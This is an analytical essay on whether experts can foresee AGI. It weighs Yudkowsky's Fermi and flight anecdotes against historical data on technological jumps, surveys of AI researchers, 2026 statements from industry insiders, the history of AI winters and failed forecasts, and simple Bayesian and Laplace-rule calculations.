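Szilard immediately saw that uranium might emit spare neutrons when it split, and he wanted physicists to keep the idea secret. He asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. People who warn about AI still tell this story, for example in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares.

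This seems to be the basis for Yudkowsky's statement that Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. The arithmetic is fair, but the statement makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had spoken about it at a private meeting in Washington. According to a recollection published by Web of Stories, nobody knew at the end of January 1939 whether fission released extra neutrons. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found some in an experiment that took one afternoon, and Fermi soon found them too. He then spent months working with Szilard on a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, who was on the team that achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, dates it to 2 December 1942.

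Fermi gave his 10% estimate before a decisive experiment, and he had reason to abandon it within weeks. One such case doesn't show that he judged badly, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi said in 1940 that useful fission power was fifty years away. That would be a better example, but Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't kept the citation.

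By Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking every precaution. Szilard acted on his view and, with his fellow physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. Roosevelt appointed a committee that October. All this happened without a recognised warning, three years before the first reactor worked.

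Most physicists reacted differently. Badash and colleagues describe it as "common knowledge" in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer, and the press covered fission. Yet nuclear physicists thought the application was too distant to think through carefully, and that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's argument, because experts recognised a public sign six years before Hiroshima and most of them still thought they had decades. The same evidence counts against his suggestion that outsiders had no inkling until the Hiroshima headlines, although wartime secrecy did hide the work's progress.

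### The forecasts that nobody quotes

In a MetaFilter discussion of the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), one reader complained that Yudkowsky had offered a couple of anecdotes without saying how typical they were. This objection is serious because someone who starts from inventions that surprised people and looks back for quotations will always find experts who were wrong.

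Many other forecasts about atomic energy were too optimistic. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycle lamps. A few years later the press claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the Earth. Radium did make watch dials glow, but it never powered vehicles or heated homes. In 1922 F. W. Aston, a physicist at Cambridge, told the British Association that fusing the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to take the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. More than a century later, no fusion power station supplies electricity to the public. The MetaFilter readers joked about how long fusion had been ten years away.

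A person in 1933 who dismissed every hope of power from the atom would have been wrong about fission, right about radium engines and, so far, right about fusion power. People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because fission proved it wrong, but hardly anyone collects the doubts that proved right, such as those about the radium bicycle lamp.

Yudkowsky warned that hindsight makes the past look more predictable than it was, because historians know which signs turned out to matter. Hindsight also makes the doubters look more foolish than they were. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, now seems prophetic for calling the Earth a storehouse of explosives in 1903, but he had no mechanism and no date. Readers at the time had no obvious way to tell his warning from the talk of radium-driven cars. Measuring how often experts miss what is coming would require a list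 of dated forecasts, chosen without regard to what happened next, and a count of how many came true on time.

### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts measured how often technologies suddenly leap ahead of their past trends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. The team extrapolated each trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new development had delivered at once.

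| Size of the jump | Clear departure from the trend? | Events |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 years of progress | Yes | 10 |
| 10 to 100 years | Yes | 5 |
| At least 10 years | No, the earlier trend was too unclear | 48 |

Yudkowsky's examples, flight and fission, are both among the ten largest jumps, so they are unusually abrupt cases. Over a thousand years, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

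Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one jump of more than 100 years. Grace treats this as an upper limit for technology in general, since people had suggested many of the trends because they expected jumps in them. The trends without a clear jump included particle accelerator performance, transatlantic cable capacity and the playing strength of chess programs. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out.

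Across all the trends, large jumps occurred about once every thousand years per trend. That rate understates how often they happen now, because some of the records go back thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800. A more useful figure is that large jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress measured. The data are rough, and Grace had to judge which departures were clear. She thought that further checking might change the list of ten by one or two events, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

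An abrupt advance isn't necessarily a surprise, though, and the study didn't measure what people expected. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 cut the time to send a short message from over a week to hours, but it followed several failed attempts, and anyone who knew of them could see what success would mean. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was far faster than any aircraft. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump, because a missile has to travel very fast to reach another continent.

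The jump in 1919 had a similar cause. Aircraft had been improving in speed and range since 1903, but their speed didn't matter on the Atlantic route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. If the Wrights' first aeroplane had had the range, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold, are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). Within about a year in the late 1980s, researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin.

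### What "decades away" is worth

Some surprise is unavoidable even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose a technology has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The expected wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years, and it remains 20 years for as long as the technology hasn't arrived. A forecaster who knows the odds exactly will therefore still be correct to estimate a wait of about 20 years at the start of the year in which the technology appears.

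She would be more helpful if she gave probabilities. The same assumption implies a 5% chance of arrival this year and a 23% chance within five years (1 − 0.95⁵), so an early arrival should not astonish anyone who heard those figures. Wright's fifty years was overconfident if taken literally as a promise that nobody would fly before 1951. A more generous reading treats it as an expected wait, which corresponds to a 2% chance of flight each year and about a 4% chance within two years.

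Holding the chance of a chain reaction constant at 5% also ignores what physicists learned. The chance rose sharply when Hahn and Strassmann's result became known, and again on the afternoon when Szilard and Zinn saw the neutrons.

A second calculation shows how far an expert's dismissal should lower someone's estimate. Say that "near" means within five years, and that before hearing from the expert a person puts the chance that a technology is near at 10%. Experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when the technology really is far off, and 70% of the time when it is near. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is near after such a statement is

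(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.88 ≈ 8%

The statement has barely changed the estimate. The table keeps the 90% fixed and varies how often experts say "decades away" when the technology is near.

| Experts say "decades away" when it is near | Chance it is near if they say so | Chance it is near if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 4% | 44% |

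Yudkowsky's examples don't show which row is correct, because he picked them from cases where the technology was near and somebody had said otherwise. But they are evidence against the idea that experts rarely make this mistake. If the middle row is correct, an expert who stops saying "decades away" is much more informative than one who keeps saying it, because experts often say it whether or not the technology is near.

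Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when their opinions are independent. With the middle row's figures, five independent dismissals would reduce the 10% to about 3%. But the experts may all lack the same piece of knowledge. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* lists Rabi, Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan and Einstein among the physicists who agreed with Rutherford. None of them knew about fission in 1933, so their agreement added much less evidence than four independent opinions would have.

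A dismissal doesn't raise the chance above the person's initial 10% in any row. If experts' assurances are worthless, the estimate stays at 10%. The history of flight and fission is a good reason not to rule out AGI just because researchers call it distant, but it isn't a reason to think AGI is near.

### Is AI more like a trend or a discovery?

Rutherford could not have predicted a reactor by extrapolation, because the reaction it depends on was still unknown. Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain why they arrived abruptly. They used a new physical phenomenon, they received sudden and massive investment, they were already worth building on a huge scale by the time people understood they were possible, and they work only above a critical mass of material.

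The first three fit AI poorly if AGI can come from scaling, which means training larger systems of a familiar kind with more data and computing power. The method would already be known, companies would already be spending heavily on it, and people would have been discussing the goal for decades. Progress might resemble that of chess programs or particle accelerators, and AI has recently improved fairly steadily on many tests. Grace and her colleagues found no substantial jump in the only two AI trends they examined, chess and image recognition, but two trends are too few to settle much.

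Grace's fourth feature, a threshold, is harder to dismiss. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons to expect one. The first is that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do, so general intelligence may appear only when the last part of some mechanism is in place. The second is that an AI system able to improve its own design might speed up its own development. The comparison with chimpanzees is weak evidence, because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies are working directly on general ability. The argument from self-improvement doesn't depend on biology, but it supports faster progress more clearly than a sudden break.

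Researchers disagree about whether scaling is enough, and few of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it to solve nearly all of their field's important problems. If AGI needs one more idea on the scale of fission, the trends may look much the same until someone has it. If it doesn't, the best comparison may be the first flights across the Atlantic, where steady improvement in aircraft had a sudden effect once their range was long enough. Aircraft designers knew how wide the ocean was and could estimate how much more range they needed, but nobody knows how much more AI has to improve to reach AGI.

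## Can the researchers closest to the work see AGI coming?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that most AI researchers can't tell how far away AGI is, because they judge by their own knowledge and by how hard their own work feels.

### Why expertise might not help

A toy example shows how much the gap between the best knowledge and average knowledge could matter. Suppose 100 teams are working towards AGI independently, and the times they would need follow a bell curve with an average of 20 years and a standard deviation of 5 years. The fastest team will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average, so AGI arrives after about 7.5 years. A researcher on an average team who honestly estimates how long her own team needs will say 20 years.

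If the standard deviation were only 2 years, the fastest team would need about 15 years. The size of her error therefore depends on how far ahead the leaders are, which she may have no way of knowing.

Researchers can infer almost nothing about when AGI will arrive from how difficult their daily work is. Once a task becomes routine, a student can do it and the researchers move on to something harder, so their own work stays difficult even as the field advances.

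Researchers may also imagine doing future work with present tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Sometimes progress doesn't require a new system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

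### The question at the conference

Yudkowsky cited the conference panel as evidence that many confident forecasts are not based on any model of progress. Most of the panelists had agreed that AGI was very far off, but only two would name a feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years.

One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, hardly better than guessing, and the panellist was "quite confident" that they would not reach 80% or 90% in two years.

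Yudkowsky reported that a paper from within weeks of the conference had already reached 70%. But no program passed 80% within the two years, and no robot could reliably empty a household dishwasher by then, so both predictions appear to have come true. The Winograd schema prediction did so only narrowly, since a language model was scoring about 90% by the summer of 2019, some months after the deadline.

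The silence is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggested, partly because his question was hard to answer. He had asked for the least impressive feat that would be impossible in two years, which means finding the exact edge of what is possible. He was right that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name things that will be impossible in two, and any panellist could have answered "AGI". But someone can be sure that a runner won't finish a marathon in an hour and still not know the fastest time she could run. The panellists also had reason to be cautious in public, because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room. Yudkowsky joked that if they named something too easy, Hassabis would have his company do it.

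The story does show that experts became much less certain when they had to be specific. If they can't say what AI will do in two years, they should at least give a wide range of dates for AGI.

### Two wordings and two dates

Surveys provide better evidence, because they record many researchers' estimates before anyone knows the outcome. The survey that Yudkowsky cited is now ten years old, but it remains the clearest example of how unstable such estimates can be. Researchers who answered *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in 2016 gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A random subset answered a question about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. They gave that a 50% chance within 122 years. (Yudkowsky quoted 44 and 121.)

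Researchers gave a later date for when machines could do every occupation than for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. These answers are inconsistent, because every occupation is made up of tasks. Researchers gave the same contradictory answers in later surveys in the series, which AI Impacts runs. The table gives the year by which researchers thought each event was 50% likely to have happened.

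| Answers collected | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest results come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio about the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026. The 2022 and 2023 dates for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers moved their forecast for when AI could do every task slightly earlier, but moved their forecast for when it could do every occupation 26 years later. It is hard to see what they could have learned about AI that would justify both changes.

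Yudkowsky thought this happens when people are asked for a number they can't estimate and have a sense of which answer sounds respectable. The order of the questions may be a simpler explanation. Before people estimated a date for all occupations, they estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and for one that they expected to be automated especially late. After giving later and later dates, they may have felt that the last one should be later still. In either case, the wording moved the estimates by decades, so many respondents can't have had a settled view of when AGI would arrive.

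Other results from the 2016 survey support the same conclusion. Some respondents estimated the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task, and others estimated the chance by a given year. The first group's dates were about 30% closer, after adjusting for other differences. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date a researcher gave. If these are even rough measures of knowledge, knowing more about machine learning didn't lead people towards any particular answer.

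Survey forecasts also depend on who takes part. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that which conference they attended significantly affected every forecast. Those at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were less uncertain. People who think AGI is close are more likely to attend such a conference.

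Despite these problems, the changes over time are informative, because similar researchers have answered the same question. The forecast date for every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. In eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. All three revisions were towards an earlier date. If researchers had been equally likely to revise in either direction, this would have happened one time in eight. It is therefore only weak evidence that their forecasts are consistently too late. But the revisions do count against the idea that researchers say "decades away" whatever happens.

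### What the experts predicted and what happened

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

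The 2050 date is conditional, so it makes AGI sound closer than the experts' answers imply. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 40% by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065, on the same condition. If the overall chance rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people. The forecast is also for when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be well after someone builds it.

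In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, while 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much easier test than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The sample is small, so the percentages are unreliable. Still, if about a fifth of researchers think AGI has arrived and half think its key idea is missing, they seem unlikely to all recognise the same sign that it is near.

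Nobody can check the forecasts for AGI itself yet, but the dates of some shorter-term forecasts have passed. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to translate about as well as a fluent amateur in eight years, which looks about right. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff in less than six years, but robots missed that date. They thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Nine years after the survey, AI systems were already winning gold medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The researchers made large errors in both directions and misjudged which tasks would be hard.

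Specialist forecasters did no better on the olympiad. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 forecasters. According to the institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level performance by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. As with Fermi's ten per cent, one surprise can't show that either group judged badly. But the experts' probability was nearly four times the superforecasters', so knowing the field may have helped in this case.

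The 2026 panel also seems to have underestimated progress. One question used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in skilled-human working time, for a system to complete it 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Eighteen days after the survey opened, the best figure had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

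In 2017, Grace and her colleagues gave a reason for asking experts anyway. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods, and experts can extend those trends. They also noted that the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. This is a fair defence of forecasts about things people already measure, but it helps less with AGI, because researchers would also need to know how far the trend has to go, and averaging can't remove a mistake they all share.

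### What people inside the companies say

Yudkowsky expected eminent researchers to keep dismissing the danger in public, but by 2026 several senior people at the leading AI companies were acknowledging it.

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports his statement alongside one from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He must therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that sufficiently powerful AI will exist within the decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm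 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The essay concedes that there may be blatant signs shortly before AGI. Even so, its readers in 2017 would not have expected a leading company's chief scientist to say publicly that AI development might be starting to accelerate itself.

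These companies also stand to gain from seeming close to AGI, because it can attract investors, customers and staff, and their employees may own shares. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former laboratory staff, and one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people from safety teams were over-represented, so the interviews can't show how common the interviewees' fears are.

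Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and denied that the warnings were marketing. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers chose milder words for the press than they used in private. If he is right, they are still understating their fears in public to "sound sensible", much as Yudkowsky would predict. This is one man's account of private conversations, but Coxon had resigned, so he had less to gain from persuading investors that his former employers were close to success.

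Some researchers outside the companies have changed their minds too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that people had expected AI in decades or centuries and that it might now be only a few years away, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He is an academic, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for his view.

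Researchers inside and outside the companies still tend to disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that it would cause explosive growth. The company researchers may know more because they have seen systems that the academics haven't. They may also have joined a company because they already thought AGI was close, or have adopted their colleagues' beliefs. The interviews don't show which of these explanations are right. An outsider reading Pachocki's statement can't tell either, because he based it on results that outsiders can't examine.

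### How secrecy widens the gap

In 2017 a researcher could learn a lot about the best AI systems by reading published papers. Companies now publish less, so surveys of researchers have become a worse guide to what the best-informed people think. For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% of them responded, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented because their employers publish less in those venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out.

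Even a survey conducted quickly can lag behind events. METR had evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, before the Forecasting Research Institute's panel opened. A few people may therefore have already known most of the answer when the experts predicted how far the record would rise by December.

In the earlier example, secrecy makes the teams more unequal. Other teams can copy the ideas that leaders publish, so the average team catches up and its researchers get a better view of what is possible. If the leaders keep their methods secret, the fastest team can pull further ahead, and the average researcher can infer less about the date from her own prospects. The people Field and colleagues interviewed often worried that AI would speed up AI research in secret.

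Yudkowsky's critics can reply that if a project close to AGI would probably leave visible traces, the absence of traces is evidence that no such project exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how well a company could hide its progress. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that some project is within two years of AGI, and then sees nothing unusual. Her estimate should fall to about 2% if a project that close would have a 20% chance of staying hidden, but only to about 8% if it would have an 80% chance. Seeing nothing unusual is therefore weaker evidence when companies keep their best models to themselves.

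## Do failed promises of AI justify doubting that AGI is near?

Experts called flight and fission distant shortly before they were achieved. In the MetaFilter discussion of *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI has had "the exact opposite problem", because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. Another reader, who had taken a degree in AI nearly twenty years earlier, asked who had said so, and remembered researchers doubting that a program would beat any competent Go player in the coming decades. Both had a point, since a few founders of the field made wildly optimistic forecasts in its first fifteen years, but most researchers stopped making them after that.

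### What the pioneers promised

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), an address the two wrote together and Herbert Simon delivered after a dinner in Pittsburgh in November 1957, contains the best-known early forecasts. It predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the address.

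Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such statements to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate them. For example, Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That defence is weak, because people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, and Simon explicitly separated what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do.

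The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the journalist is unreliable. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor was capable of exploring the moon for months.

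Between 1959 and 1970, the mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his central guess for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence by about fifteen years. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, if anyone built one within the century. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

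Other scientists were unconvinced at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually learn to read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that machines clever enough to take over were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. More than half chose a date that has now passed, but only about a quarter made the 20-year forecast that people remember.

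### The winters

AI funding collapsed twice after periods of excitement. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, so it asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view, which he prepared in two months. In Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, though even there results had often fallen short of expectations. He was much harsher about general-purpose robots, which researchers defended as the link between those two areas. One of his main technical complaints was that methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The US defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding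 around the same time.

Excitement returned with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with projects of their own. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But expert systems proved expensive to maintain, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and the Japanese project fell well short of its aims.

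The second boom is weak evidence for the claim that people have always said AGI was ten years away, because hardly anybody promised AGI during it. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement was mainly about narrow commercial programs. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn one another against overselling.

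Self-driving cars are a similar recent case. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been offering the public driverless rides since 2020, but only in a few cities. As with chess, the technology came later than promised, but anyone who had concluded that it would never come was also wrong.

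### Is the record as bad as people remember?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made from the 1950s onwards, and reduced each to a single year. In 34 of them (36%), that year was 16 to 25 years away, which is a noticeable cluster but well short of a majority. They also found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

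The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala took one column to record who was an expert, when it recorded how each person arrived at a date. As a result, some people, including Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong redid the comparison, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. The samples are small, but Armstrong thought that all three groups still chose that range more often than other dates, which gives some support to the joke that AGI is always about 20 years away.

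Armstrong and Sotala also compared 15 failed predictions with the whole collection, found the same pattern, and inferred that newer forecasts probably suffer from the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. If forecasters in 1990 had divided evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years, the first two groups would have failed by 2011 and the third would not. A list of failures would then contain only the shorter forecasts, whatever forecasters as a whole believed, and would make the profession look worse than it was.

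There is still good evidence of early optimism. All six predictions in the collection from before 1980 gave a time shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of that would be 0.5⁶, or under 2%. But six is a small sample, and the much larger 1972 survey doesn't show the same optimism. The collection is also narrow. About 70% of the individual forecasts Muehlhauser sorted came from a single series of interviews, the earliest AI scientists, or a close-knit group of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky.

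AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) roughly estimates that the median forecast may be about two decades too early because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and less than one further decade too early because people are more likely to publish exciting dates. Under both guesses, a public forecast of ten years should become a little under forty. That is a large correction, but in Russell's thought experiment people would start thinking today about a spaceship due in thirty years.

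Forecasts that underestimated AI progress have become easier to find. Levermore (2023) judged that since 2016 AI had progressed faster than surveyed researchers expected in writing text and code, but slower in games and robotics.

### The price of saying "soon"

Researchers remember this history, and it affects what they are willing to say. The AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he urged colleagues to avoid another AI winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". A young researcher learns that talk of human-level AI could make everyone in the field lose their grants. In the earlier toy formula, this history lowers q, the share of colleagues she expects to approve, even if her own estimate p stays the same.

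This supports Yudkowsky's account of why an alarm would be hard to sound, and it weakens the evidence on both sides. Few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, many because they had learned how hard it was. But researchers who feared ridicule would also have kept quiet, so an outsider can infer less from the silence about when AGI will arrive than it seems.

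Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of how much false alarms reduce responses to later warnings. Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

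Deaths are a better measure than self-reports, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully control for. Neither study applies directly to AI. A tornado warning comes from one official agency and expires within the hour, whereas an individual's forecast of AGI in twenty years takes twenty years to fail, by which time other people have made new ones. People then distrust the whole subject, including forecasters who never made a bad forecast.

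### What a worthless forecast is worth

The earlier calculation about experts who say "decades away" also applies to promises. If researchers are just as likely to say "ten years" when AGI is near as when it is far away, their saying it is no evidence that AGI is near, and no evidence that it is far away either.

The promise would count against AGI being near only if people made it more often when AGI was distant. This can happen if poor progress makes people promise more. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, recalled in the early 1980s that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But this tendency would have to be strong to matter much. If researchers make the promise 60% of the time when AGI is far and 50% of the time when it is near, hearing it lowers a 12% prior probability that AGI is near only to about 10%.

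The sceptic has a better argument than the broken promises, which is that people have tried to build AGI for decades without success. Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a number. Assume that AGI has the same unknown chance θ of arriving each year, and that at the start every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of n years without AGI is the integral of (1 − θ)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). After n such years, the chance that AGI arrives within the next m is therefore

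1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

If we count from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, 70 years have passed without AGI. The chance that it arrives in the next ten years is then 10/81, or about 12%.

| Year | Years without AGI | Chance in the next ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 | 91% | 1 |
| 1976 | 20 | 32% | 21 |
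| 2006 | 50 | 16% | 51 |
| 2026 | 70 | 12% | 71 |

The formula doesn't include the number of people who made failed predictions, so 70 years without AGI would still give 12% even if nobody had ever promised anything.

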